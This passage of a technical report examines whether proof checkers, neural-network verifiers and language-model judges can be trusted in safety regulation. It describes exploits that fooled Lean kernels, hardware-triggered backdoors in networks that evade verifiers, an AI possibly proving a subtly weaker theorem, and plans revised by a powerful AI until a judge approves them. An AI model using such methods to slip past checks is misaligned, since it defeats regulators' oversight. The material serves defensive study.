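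*sm* + ((1 − *s*)*m*)<sup>2</sup>

If *m* is one in 1,000 and *s* is one in ten, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The total is about one in 10,000, so the second checker reduces the risk tenfold instead of a thousandfold. A third checker with the same shared faults would hardly help, because it would shrink only the second term. To reduce the total to two in a million, the developers would have to cut the shared fraction to one in 1,000.

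Separately written programs do share faults. In a well-known experiment from 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 student-written versions of one program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The Lean Kernel Arena, which runs competing Lean checkers on the same files, shows a similar pattern. In its round of late November 2026, 36 entries faced 97 invalid proofs. Nine entries accepted at least one of these proofs, and six of the nine accepted the same one. (Judging by their names, some of the six are variants of each other, which would account for part of the overlap.)

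These rates, like a clean record of use, don't apply to a proof that somebody has chosen. If a faulty proof exists that gets past both checkers, its chance of acceptance is 1, and the only protection is the difficulty of finding it.

Even so, fooling both checkers can be hard, because an attacker who knows one fault in each cannot just put both exploits into the same proof. Each checker would reject the step that exploits the other's fault, and every step has to pass both. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both checkers by exploiting two unrelated faults.

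### How nanoda and lean4lean performed

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is the main external checker for Lean. The official kernel failed to check certain parts of a data type, so it would accept any expression placed there. Nanoda did check those parts, but it mishandled projections, which take one field out of a record. A projection names the type of record it applies to, and nanoda did not verify that name. According to de Moura, the Collatz proof contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted, in a part that the official kernel did not check.

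When two checkers are used together, a missing check in one of them is an especially bad fault. The Lean Language Reference notes that the nature of the kernel's fault made it possible to exploit unrelated faults in an external checker, nanoda, at the same time. If the kernel had applied a wrong rule at that point, the attacker would have needed an expression that both the wrong rule and nanoda accepted.

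Bailey's checker, nanoda, had already been fixed by then, but the proof passed a version that was a week old. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date. This is reasonable advice for mathematicians, but a regulator that had frozen its qualified version of nanoda before the fix would have accepted the proof.

Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel. Mario Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it, and *Lean4Lean* reports that it runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel. Its code for these data types is a port of the official kernel's, so it lacked the same check. By Pothon's definition, the two programs do not count as dissimilar in that area, although they are written in different languages.

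Nanoda did better on the faults found later. It caught all six problems from Daniel Selsam's first search at OpenAI. Selsam then reported three more soundness faults, which Lean (2026) describes in the 14 September release notes for version 4.34.0.

| Fault in Lean's official checker | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parts of data types (Collatz) | A week-old version accepted the false proof because of its own fault |
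| Six problems from Selsam's first search | Caught |
| Stored comparisons | Caught |
| Undecided propositions | Accepted the false proof too |
| Overflowing memory counter | Not affected |

The kernel stored the results of its comparisons. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it treated A as equal to C. But the kernel's equality test is not always transitive, so its result could depend on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. An OpenAI agent built two separate exploits from this fault, and nanoda rejected both.

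The next fault concerns a safeguard in Lean's kernel. Lean's logic treats all proofs of the same claim as equal, so the kernel must stop anyone from extracting data that differs between them. To do this, it checks whether a term's type is a proposition. When the kernel could not decide, it treated the type as not a proposition and skipped the safeguard instead of rejecting the term. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the fault. Lean4lean failed on the Collatz fault but probably not on this one, which is an argument for running more than two checkers.

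The last fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. A 32-bit counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and an attacker could turn the resulting corruption into a proof of a contradiction. The fault did not affect checkers that did not use Lean's runtime.

### The missing specification

Lean's checkers may share faults partly because nobody has written down exactly what a Lean checker must do. In an early 2026 discussion, Breitner (2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*) remarked that there was "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". He also asked whether that kernel should be the specification, including its odd behaviour in unusual cases. A developer who learns what a checker must do from the official code may copy its mistakes.

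Pothon's definition of dissimilar tools requires both tools to meet the same operational requirements. It therefore presupposes a document that sets out those requirements, and Lean has no such document. A regulator who wanted two dissimilar checkers would have to pay for one first. Breitner's experience suggests that writing it would be useful in itself. He wrote small test files to help people build new checkers one feature at a time, and the files uncovered faults in both nanoda and lean4lean.

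Checkers can also share faults through the software they depend on. Chow (2025), in *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, worried that somebody auditing a proof would be tempted to use the original prover's version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. Since version 4.34.0, Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean produce unsound results in unusual cases. Two separately written checkers that both used one of those earlier versions could both have accepted a false sum.

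### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson doubts that separate checkers are worth the trouble. He wrote on his blog, Machine Logic, on 30 July that he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a prover's kernel had missed. A separate check requires the prover to store complete proofs, which Paulson compares to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz affair, both the kernel and the independent checker failed.

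Lean proofs can be large. Mathlib's stored proofs come to 5.9 gigabytes. In Breitner's discussion, James Hanson pointed out that an elementary fact about adding whole numbers takes 572 lines in Lean's export format, including the definitions it depends on.

De Moura's postmortem came out two days after Paulson's post. It does not mention Paulson but contains an answer to him, which is that nanoda had by then caught every problem from Selsam's first search. De Moura also counts the kernel's isolation from untrusted code as a main advantage of stored proofs. Lean (2026) had already argued in a June presentation that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone". Before Lean's troubles, Adams proposed independent audits of large formal proofs in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, using the proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres as an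 example.

Paulson's point still holds in a narrower form, because Selsam found these faults while attacking the official kernel, and on this evidence nanoda has not exposed a false theorem that somebody believed. But a regulator mainly needs to know whether a second checker would have blocked the false proofs, and nanoda would have blocked most of them.

The computing time is also easier to justify for a regulator than for a mathematician who rechecks work all day. The Arena converts the number of instructions a checker executes into time on a single processor. By this measure, checking all of Mathlib takes 33.7 minutes with the official kernel, 16 with nanoda and 40.3 with lean4lean. Running all three takes an hour and a half, and a regulator would have to run them only once for each submission and again after each patch.

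False rejections may be a bigger problem. If a proof must pass every checker, any one of them can block it. In the November round, lean4lean accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs but rejected seven of the 150 valid ones, including a large proof about the equations of fluid flow. A regulator could investigate disagreements instead of automatically refusing the proof, as Lean's developers do when they ask users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree. Someone with enough expertise and independence would then have to decide which checker was right.

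### con-leche, a checker with a proof

Version 4.35.0 of Lean, released in October 2026, comes with four extra kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. One command checks a user's project with all four and with a version of the official kernel that stops if something corrupts its memory. De Moura describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent.

Here, "consistent" means that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions and theorems con-leche has accepted so far in a file. A model interprets every type and term in the environment as a set, in a way that makes all the accepted theorems true. The proof shows that such a model always exists. A contradiction is false under every interpretation, so con-leche can never accept one. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind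 the Collatz fault, whatever proof an attacker submits, which no number of tests could do.

The result assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that gives an idea of how strong the assumption is. Werner translated a type theory related to Lean's into ordinary set theory plus a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the ordinary axioms cannot prove they exist. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in that extended set theory, and this assumption is probably the least worrying part of the chain.

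A more practical concern is that the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof and, if it still has a fault, could have accepted a wrong proof that con-leche is consistent. An honest mistake would be unlikely to trigger such a fault, and other kernels can check the same work. The Arena's tests include an export of the con-leche project, and nanoda accepts it.

The proof also concerns con-leche's source code, while users run a compiled program. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could make the two behave differently. The counter overflow and the fault behind Trail of Bits' joke proof were both bugs of this sort, and a proof about the function's logical definition would not have helped with either.

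To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm, meaning roughly that it accepts nothing the original would reject. Con-ron relies on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both, so he recommends checking a proof with both con-leche and con-ron.

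This reverses the usual advice about redundancy. Con-leche and con-ron deliberately use the same algorithm, so as a pair they would fail Pothon's test of independent development. But the consistency proof covers that algorithm, and the programs differ in the layers the proof does not cover. A mistake in the theorem statement or in Lean's logic would still affect both.

Con-leche is also fast. De Moura reports that it checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight parallel threads. On the Arena's single-processor measure, it takes 17 minutes, about half as long as the official kernel, and con-ron takes less than ten. Neither accepts any of the Arena's invalid proofs, but both decline to process three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones.

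### Candle and Rocq

Other provers reached this point earlier. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate". HOL Light has a much simpler logic than Lean, and its kernel is only a few hundred lines long. Candle's soundness proof, unlike con-leche's, covers the machine code, because the team compiled Candle with CakeML, a compiler that has itself been proved correct. A different prover, HOL4, checked the proof. Ramana Kumar, who later published the false Collatz proof, was a member of the Candle team.

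Rocq, the prover formerly called Coq, has a logic closer to Lean's. The MetaRocq project used Rocq to prove that a checker for Rocq's core language is correct, assuming that every computation in that language eventually stops. The verified checker is a separate program that omits some of Rocq's features, and most users still rely on the unverified kernel.

Lean4lean is a similar project for Lean, and in October de Moura expected its verification to be complete within a few months. The unfinished proof gave no protection against the Collatz fault in July because it did not yet cover the data types involved. De Moura says Carneiro would have discovered the fault when he tried to prove that part correct, because the proof would have failed. A finished proof will matter more for lean4lean than for most checkers. Lean4lean follows the official kernel's design very closely, so proving one correct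 is a good way to find faults in the other.

### What credit DO-330 would give

A proof of consistency would not lower a checker's qualification level, because the level depends on how people use the tool. Under section 11.5, the applicant first determines the level and then shows that an unusual method meets that level's objectives. No authority is known to have assessed a proof like con-leche's in this way, so what follows is an inference from the objectives.

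One objective at TQL-5 is to show that the tool meets its operational requirements. For the requirement that the checker never accepts a contradiction, con-leche's proof is stronger evidence than any test suite. The team would still need to meet the other 13 objectives and test the compiled program, for instance to confirm that it displays "accepted" only when the checker has accepted something.

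The proof would be more useful at TQL-3, where somebody must verify the source code against detailed requirements. A reviewer might overlook a missing check in a long, complicated function, but the proof attempt would fail and expose it. Consistency is only one requirement, though, and the developer would still need evidence for the others, including that the checker accepts valid proofs.

DO-330 also has rules for tools used to develop or verify another tool. The official Lean kernel could miss an error in con-leche but could not insert one, so it would need only TQL-5, however demanding con-leche's level. Oddly, the argument for con-leche would then depend on a program that a user can qualify without looking at its code. The Lean compiler could insert an error, so it would need the same level as con-leche unless somebody verified its output. Nobody is likely to qualify the compiler at TQL-3.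 Running con-ron on every proof might count as verifying the compiler's output, but an authority would have to agree.

MTU's mix of proof, tests and experience from use for the CompCert compiler would suit con-leche too.

### When an AI wrote both the checker and the proof

Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. If Claude had written only the program and a set of tests, a regulator would have good reason to worry, because the same misunderstanding could affect both. A formal proof gives stronger assurance because a kernel checks every step, whoever wrote it. If the checking algorithm let contradictions through, by accident or design, the consistency theorem would be false and could have no valid proof, so the proof protects against deliberate flaws in a way that human review cannot match.

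People must still read the theorem, because an AI system could prove a slightly weaker statement, or one about a slightly different program, and the kernel would accept the proof. De Moura says that Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean, partly to make their specifications easier to validate. The code that reads the submitted file also needs attention. A participant in Breitner's discussion observed that this code can change the meaning of a theorem, and even a consistent checker would then approve the wrong claim.

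The proof itself could also conceivably exploit a fault in the kernel that checked it. Nobody has suggested that the proof does this here, but AI systems found several such faults in the months before con-leche's release. Checking the proof with kernels that Claude did not write, such as nanoda, is an easy precaution.

AI authorship also weakens one of the main objections to proving tools correct, that people must redo the proof whenever the tool changes. Adjedj is now renovating the official kernel, and Breitner is making the same changes to con-leche and repairing its proof along the way. If AI can do most of such repairs, developers could patch a verified checker as quickly as an ordinary one, rechecking its consistency proof each time.

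But AI makes independence harder to establish. DO-330 describes independent development in terms of separate personnel, and its committee, which finished in 2011, did not have to consider whether two runs of the same model count as separate people. Such runs share their training, so they may well misread a specification in the same way. Regulators should treat everything from one model family as the work of a single developer. If Claude wrote one checker, people or another company's model should write the second, especially when Claude also wrote the proofs to be checked.

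## Verifiers for neural networks, and verifiers that are neural networks

A neural network verifier has to find its own proof, because training produces millions of weights and no explanation of why they work. People therefore have to trust its search and arithmetic as well as its logic.

### How bounds pass through a small network

Suppose a tiny network reads the brightness of two pixels, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and decides whether a photograph shows a stop sign. It computes

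*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*m* = 2*h*<sub>1</sub> − 9*h*<sub>2</sub>

and answers "stop sign" when the margin *m* is positive. (Engineers call the function max(0, *z*), which turns negative numbers into zero, a ReLU.) If both pixels have brightness 5, then *h*<sub>1</sub> is 10, *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0 and *m* is 20.

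A robustness property requires the answer to stay the same when the input changes slightly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines it for any classifier. Let *x*\* be the original input, *y* its class and ε the largest change allowed. For every input within ε of *x*\*, the network's score for *y* must be at least as high as its score for any other class. In the example, *m* must stay positive when each pixel changes by at most 1.

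The simplest method carries a range through each step. Both pixels lie between 4 and 6, so their sum lies between 8 and 12, and so does *h*<sub>1</sub>. Their difference lies between −2 and 2, so *h*<sub>2</sub> lies between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 2 × 8 − 9 × 2 = −2. This is below zero, so the verifier must return "unknown". The bound is too pessimistic because it combines *h*<sub>1</sub> = 8, which requires both pixels to be 4, with *h*<sub>2</sub> = 2, which requires the first to be 6 and the second to be 4.

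A better method keeps track of how each value depends on the pixels. While the difference stays between −2 and 2, *h*<sub>2</sub> is never more than (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)/2 + 1. Substituting this into the formula for the margin gives

*m* ≥ −2.5*x*<sub>1</sub> + 6.5*x*<sub>2</sub> − 9

The right-hand side is lowest when *x*<sub>1</sub> is 6 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 4, where it equals 2. The margin is always positive, so the verifier can return "verified".

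The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois, works this way on graphics processors (GPUs). When its bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as *x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> < *x*<sub>2</sub>, and bounds each separately. Marabou, another verifier, also tightens bounds but builds on methods from SMT solvers.

Such tools now handle some large networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Size is a poor guide to the difficulty of verification, though. On six much smaller classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property.

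### How rounding produces a false "verified"

Computers store most fractions and large numbers approximately. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, represents every whole number exactly only up to 2<sup>24</sup>, or 16,777,216. The next number it can represent is 2<sup>24</sup> + 2, so adding 1 to 2<sup>24</sup> gives 2<sup>24</sup>.

Suppose a network's margin for some input is

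2<sup>24</sup> − (2<sup>24</sup> + 1) + 0.5

The true value is −0.5, so the network gives the wrong answer. A verifier that works in single precision and ignores rounding error loses the 1, computes +0.5 and reports "verified". A verifier that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up places the number in brackets between 2<sup>24</sup> and 2<sup>24</sup> + 2, gets a lower bound of −1.5, and reports "unknown".

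According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues exploited this kind of error in 2021 by attacking the optimisation solver inside a verifier. The solver's rounding errors could hide a network's bad behaviour. In the same year, Jia and Rinard exploited a mismatch in precision between the verifier and the running network, searching for inputs that a verifier had declared safe but the network misclassified.

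Careful rounding defeats the first attack, but Szász and colleagues found a problem that it does not solve. Consider a margin of

2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> − 0.5

The true value is +0.5, so even a verifier with perfect arithmetic will report "verified". The car's computer, adding from left to right in single precision, gets −0.5 and misses the stop sign. It would get the right answer in double precision, or in single precision if it subtracted 2<sup>24</sup> before adding 1. The verifier has proved a true statement about the mathematical network, but the car runs a slightly different function.

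Ordinary training rarely produces numbers like these, but a dishonest developer could put them in. The sum 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> comes to 1 on some machines and 0 on others, so the rest of the network can use it to turn on bad behaviour only on the machine where the network will be deployed. Szász and colleagues built networks with such backdoors, triggered by the precision or order of the additions, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order of additions varies unpredictably, as it can when a GPU adds many numbers in parallel.

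One response is to verify the program that runs the network rather than the network's mathematical formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies whether general software verifiers can do this, and notes that earlier attempts had mixed results. It also reports that specialised verifiers can prove robustness for networks of more than a million neurons. But those verifiers work on idealised models, and the usual exchange formats for networks omit most details of the arithmetic used in the final implementation.

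### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026, 13 tools attempted up to 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them.

Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 penalties across eight tools. That total is a poor measure of soundness, because it includes cases where a tool correctly reported a violation but gave an invalid counterexample or none. Agate, an unfinished tool, received 955 of the penalties, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one.

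The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample. A tool that wrongly reports "verified" therefore loses 150 points if another tool finds a counterexample, but gains 10 points if none does.

SobolBox tests a network on well-spread sample inputs and searches near the extremes, and its developer describes its "verified" answers as unsound. It still got credit for nine proofs on one benchmark, where no other tool got more than eight. On a benchmark of vision networks, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT got full credit. ACT may have a better method for those networks, but a serious fault could have produced the same score.

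Problems with known answers are better evidence, and a qualification team could use them as validation tests. One benchmark turns 100 logic formulas into networks, half with a violation and half without. A deliberately simple tool received 14 penalties on this benchmark. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it. α,β-CROWN, whose own team proposed SoundnessBench, received its only penalty there.

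The organisers also changed how they treat rounding. In earlier years a counterexample could break the problem's rules within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right. In 2026 the counterexample's input had to obey the rules exactly, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its counterexample did not count against a rival's proof. This is fair in a competition, but a regulator should treat a property with a margin that small as unproved, since a different computer might round the result the other way.

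Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, took second place and received no penalties. Anyone who wanted to qualify it at TQL-3 would have difficulty producing detailed requirements for code that AI wrote so quickly, and finding people to review it.

### Certificates for networks

If a verifier produces a certificate for each result, its code doesn't need that review. For the stop-sign network, the certificate is just three numbers: 2.5, 6.5 and 9. The checker multiplies three known inequalities by them:

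| Known inequality | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 6 | 2.5 | 2.5*x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 15 |
| −*x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ −4 | 6.5 | −6.5*x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ −26 |
| *h*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>/2 + *x*<sub>2</sub>/2 ≤ 1 | 9 | 9*h*<sub>2</sub> − 4.5*x*<sub>1</sub> + 4.5*x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 9 |

Adding the results gives 9*h*<sub>2</sub> − 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − 2*x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ −2. The left-hand side is −*m*, so *m* is at least 2. The checker must also confirm that the third inequality follows from the ranges of the pixels.

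*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the general conditions. Write the known inequalities as *Ax* ≤ *b* and the claim as *g*<sup>T</sup>*x* ≤ β. A list of multipliers λ proves the claim if

λ ≥ 0, λ<sup>T</sup>*A* = *g*<sup>T</sup> and λ<sup>T</sup>*b* ≤ β

A similar list, called a Farkas certificate, shows that the inequalities contradict each other, which rules out a case. When the verifier splits the problem, the proof becomes a tree, and each branch must end in a certificate.

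The checker can avoid rounding errors by working with exact fractions, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes. This is possible because every floating-point number is an exact fraction. The paper also proves that a contradiction among inequalities in *d* dimensions needs at most *d* + 1 nonzero multipliers, so each branch's certificate can stay fairly short.

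The number of branches is a bigger problem. Each split can double it, so 20 splits in every branch would produce about a million certificates. Omri Isac and colleagues, who added proofs to Marabou in 2022, reported little extra running time, but they tested networks of only 300 neurons each, from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The organisers of VNN-COMP describe compulsory proofs for "verified" answers as a longer-term goal, so in 2026 tools could score on networks with millions of parameters without submitting any. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which describes work in progress, aims for shorter proofs. Each proof shows that the property holds for a simplified network and that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

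*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that Marabou checks its proofs with a built-in checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that people doubted this checker, which is written in C++, including the precision of its floating-point calculations. Those doubts led to the first checker for neural network proofs that was itself proved correct. It was not yet part of everyday tools in May 2026, when *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) still listed checking such proofs as future work for Vehicle, a language for stating properties of networks.

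A certificate in exact fractions would have exposed the errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited, because the multipliers would not have added up. It would not expose the backdoors of Szász and colleagues, because those networks have the property in exact arithmetic and the certificate would be valid.

### What the tool requirements would have to specify

DO-330 requires the tool operational requirements to describe the environment in which the tool runs. For a network verifier, they would also have to describe the computer on which the *network* will run. None of the three standards lists the necessary details, but the faults above suggest that the requirements should specify:

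- the exact network file, and the number format of the weights, the intermediate results and the running totals
- the rounding rule and the order of additions, or a requirement that the result hold for every order
- the processor, software libraries and compiler options of the running network
- the verifier's own processor and precision
- the smallest margin that counts as proved
- the operations the verifier supports, with the answer "unknown" for any others

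A verifier's guarantee may not hold on every processor the verifier can use. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, can use CPUs or GPUs, and its developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU.

A verifier could base its margin on a standard result in numerical analysis. When a computer adds *n* numbers, in any order, the rounding error is at most about *n* × *u* × *S*, where *S* is the sum of their absolute values and *u* is 2<sup>−24</sup> in single precision. In the sum with the hidden switch, *n* is 4 and *S* is about 2<sup>25</sup>, so the limit is about 8, and a verifier that used it would not accept a margin of 0.5. For an ordinary sum of 1,000 terms, each at most 1 in absolute value, the limit is about 0.06.

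However, each layer's errors feed into the next, so in a deep network the required margin may become too large for the verifier to prove anything. Szász and colleagues argue that soundness is much harder to compute for the running network than for the mathematical one.

It may be easier to switch the network to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of tiny units. Addition is then exact unless a total grows too large for the format, so the order of additions doesn't matter, and the verifier can bound the remaining rounding errors. Developers would have to convert the network before verifying it, and it might lose some accuracy.

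A new graphics card or library version could invalidate the proof, whichever arithmetic the verifier uses. DO-330 already requires a team to analyse changes in the tool's environment. A network verifier would need a similar rule for the environment in which the product runs.

### A learned judge small enough to verify

Some neural networks are themselves used as checkers. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains two small networks that classify sentences: one recognises when people ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. According to Ladner and colleagues, such networks could act as filters for larger language systems.

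Each has a single layer of 128 hidden units and takes a sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark defines a box around the points for reworded versions of each sentence, and the network must give the same answer everywhere in the box. Of 1,080 such properties, the two best tools proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662.

A counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no real sentence, so these failures are less alarming than they look. But the 418 proofs do not cover the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

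### What a language-model judge lacks

A regulator might want a much more capable judge, for example a large language model that reads an AI system's plan and decides whether it is safe. Qualification presupposes four things about a tool, and such a judge has trouble with all of them:

| What qualification presupposes | Difficulty with a language-model judge | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | "Reject dangerous plans" does not determine the right answer for each plan | Restrict the judge to properties that people can define |
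| Repeatable behaviour | The same plan can get different verdicts | Fix the settings, software and hardware |
| Identifiable versions | A company can change a model that it runs on its own servers | Archive the weights, instructions and software |
| Tests that cover the requirements | A correct verdict on one plan is weak evidence about a reworded one | None known for open-ended judgements |

Engineers can solve the second and third problems. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a developer can switch this off. The verdict may still vary because the computer adds the same numbers in a different order, but a team that controls the hardware can keep the order the same. It can also keep an exact copy of the model. A regulator could therefore require a judge to run on the regulator's own machines.

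The other two problems are much harder. If somebody can state exactly what makes a plan dangerous, such as a command to open both valves at once, an ordinary program can usually check for it. People want a language model for the cases that nobody can define in advance, and those cases have no requirement to test against. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the lack of a prior specification, limited test coverage and unpredictability among the problems of verifying AI.

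Testing ordinary software works partly because the program treats many inputs alike. If a checker rejects one proof by induction that lacks a base case, its code gives us reason to expect that it will reject the next one. A language model has no readable code of this kind.

### Checking the verdict or counting the errors

A tool needs no qualification if somebody verifies its output, and this exempts AI systems that write proofs. It also exempts an AI judge's rejections, but not its approvals. If the judge rejects a plan because step 12 opens both valves, an engineer can check step 12. An approval doesn't identify a particular step to check, so verifying it means reviewing the whole plan again.

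A regulator can therefore safely use an unqualified judge as an extra filter that can reject plans but never exempts them from another check. Any bad plans it misses then do no more harm than they would have done without it, provided that reviewers don't become less careful because they trust it. The judge could also translate a plan into a formal specification and a proof for a qualified checker, but someone would then have to confirm that the specification matches the plan.

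The alternative is to accept statistical evidence. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free records, a judge must reject about 30,000 dangerous plans without a miss to establish with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. If it misses one, the test needs about 47,000 plans. People would have to establish independently that each plan was dangerous, which would take 5,000 hours for 30,000 plans at ten minutes each.

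A large company can afford this, but the result, like a proof checker's clean record, is weak evidence about plans that an AI system has revised until the judge approved them. Statistical evidence is much stronger for a judge that screens ordinary requests from many unconnected users, because most of those users are not searching for the judge's mistakes. It would be unwise to let a judge's approval replace any other check on plans from a powerful AI system.

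### What the new AI standards say about tools

TR 5469 comes closest to grading AI used as a tool. It gives an example classification with two scales, one for how people use the AI and one for how well existing safety methods apply to it.

AI that engineers use only during development, such as an off-line support tool, has usage level B1 if the function they are developing may make automated decisions, and B2 if it may not. On the other scale, Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II can meet them partly and needs extra methods for the rest. For Class III, no set of methods was known to reduce the risk enough.

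According to the report, deep learning models will likely be in Class II or III. A language-model judge with no written requirements would probably be in Class III, and the classification provides no way to approve a Class III development tool at B1 or B2. This is stricter than IEC 61508, which would put the judge in T2. But a technical report only gives information, so nobody has to comply with it.

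ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will contain requirements. TR 5469 covers AI that helps "design and develop" safety functions. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 of TS 22440 will also cover AI that helps verify them, which would include a learned judge. Part 3, on examples of application, was a committee draft in the spring of 2026. Comments on it closed on 11 April, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS.

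For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers AI inside the vehicle. Its clause on tools concerns the software that engineers use to build AI models, not the use of an AI model as a tool.

Aviation's counterpart, ED-324, also concentrates on the product and covers aircraft systems that contain machine learning. SAE International publishes it in the United States as ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The standard was still a draft in late October 2026, when EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page gave a target of 31 December. A companion document on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. The group has considered how formal methods fit into the standard, and in 2025 EUROCAE published a video about this with Darren Cofer, who also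 worked on DO-333.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the first proposal appeared in November 2025 and covers AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA also extended its concept paper on AI to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent.

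EASA treats AI-based tools as a separate line of work. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "trustworthy AI tools" alongside rulemaking among the agency's tasks for 2024 to 2027. Developers are already building such tools. Xcert AI, a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026, helps engineers work through certification requirements and needs no qualification as long as they verify all its output.

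## What a qualified checker does not vouch for, and who approves it

A tool's qualification covers only the use that its operational requirements describe. A proof checker is used only to establish that a statement follows from certain axioms. Someone still has to make sure that the statement describes a safe machine.

### Operational requirements in plain words

None of the three standards contains requirements for proof checkers in particular, so a regulator who followed DO-330 would have to write some. A first draft might look like this:

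1. The regulator supplies the statement, every definition it uses and a list of permitted axioms. The developer supplies the proof.
2. The checker accepts only if the proof derives exactly that statement from those axioms, under the published rules of the logic.
3. In every other case, including a damaged file or a shortage of memory, the checker does not accept.
4. Nothing in the developer's files can change the checker, the regulator's files or the displayed verdict.
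5. The checker records the files, versions, settings and axioms behind each verdict.
6. All this holds on a named type of computer and operating system, for proofs up to a stated size.

Lean's comparator already takes its instructions in a similar form. Its settings file, reproduced on Lean's package index, Reservoir, names the file with the trusted statement, the file with the proposed proof, the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) asked for a tool of this kind and proposed that Lean's developers treat certain errors in it like kernel bugs, even if the fault was outside the kernel. These errors were reporting a theorem as solved when the proof used an extra axiom or established a different statement. A regulator should take the same view, because requirement 2 fails wherever the fault is.

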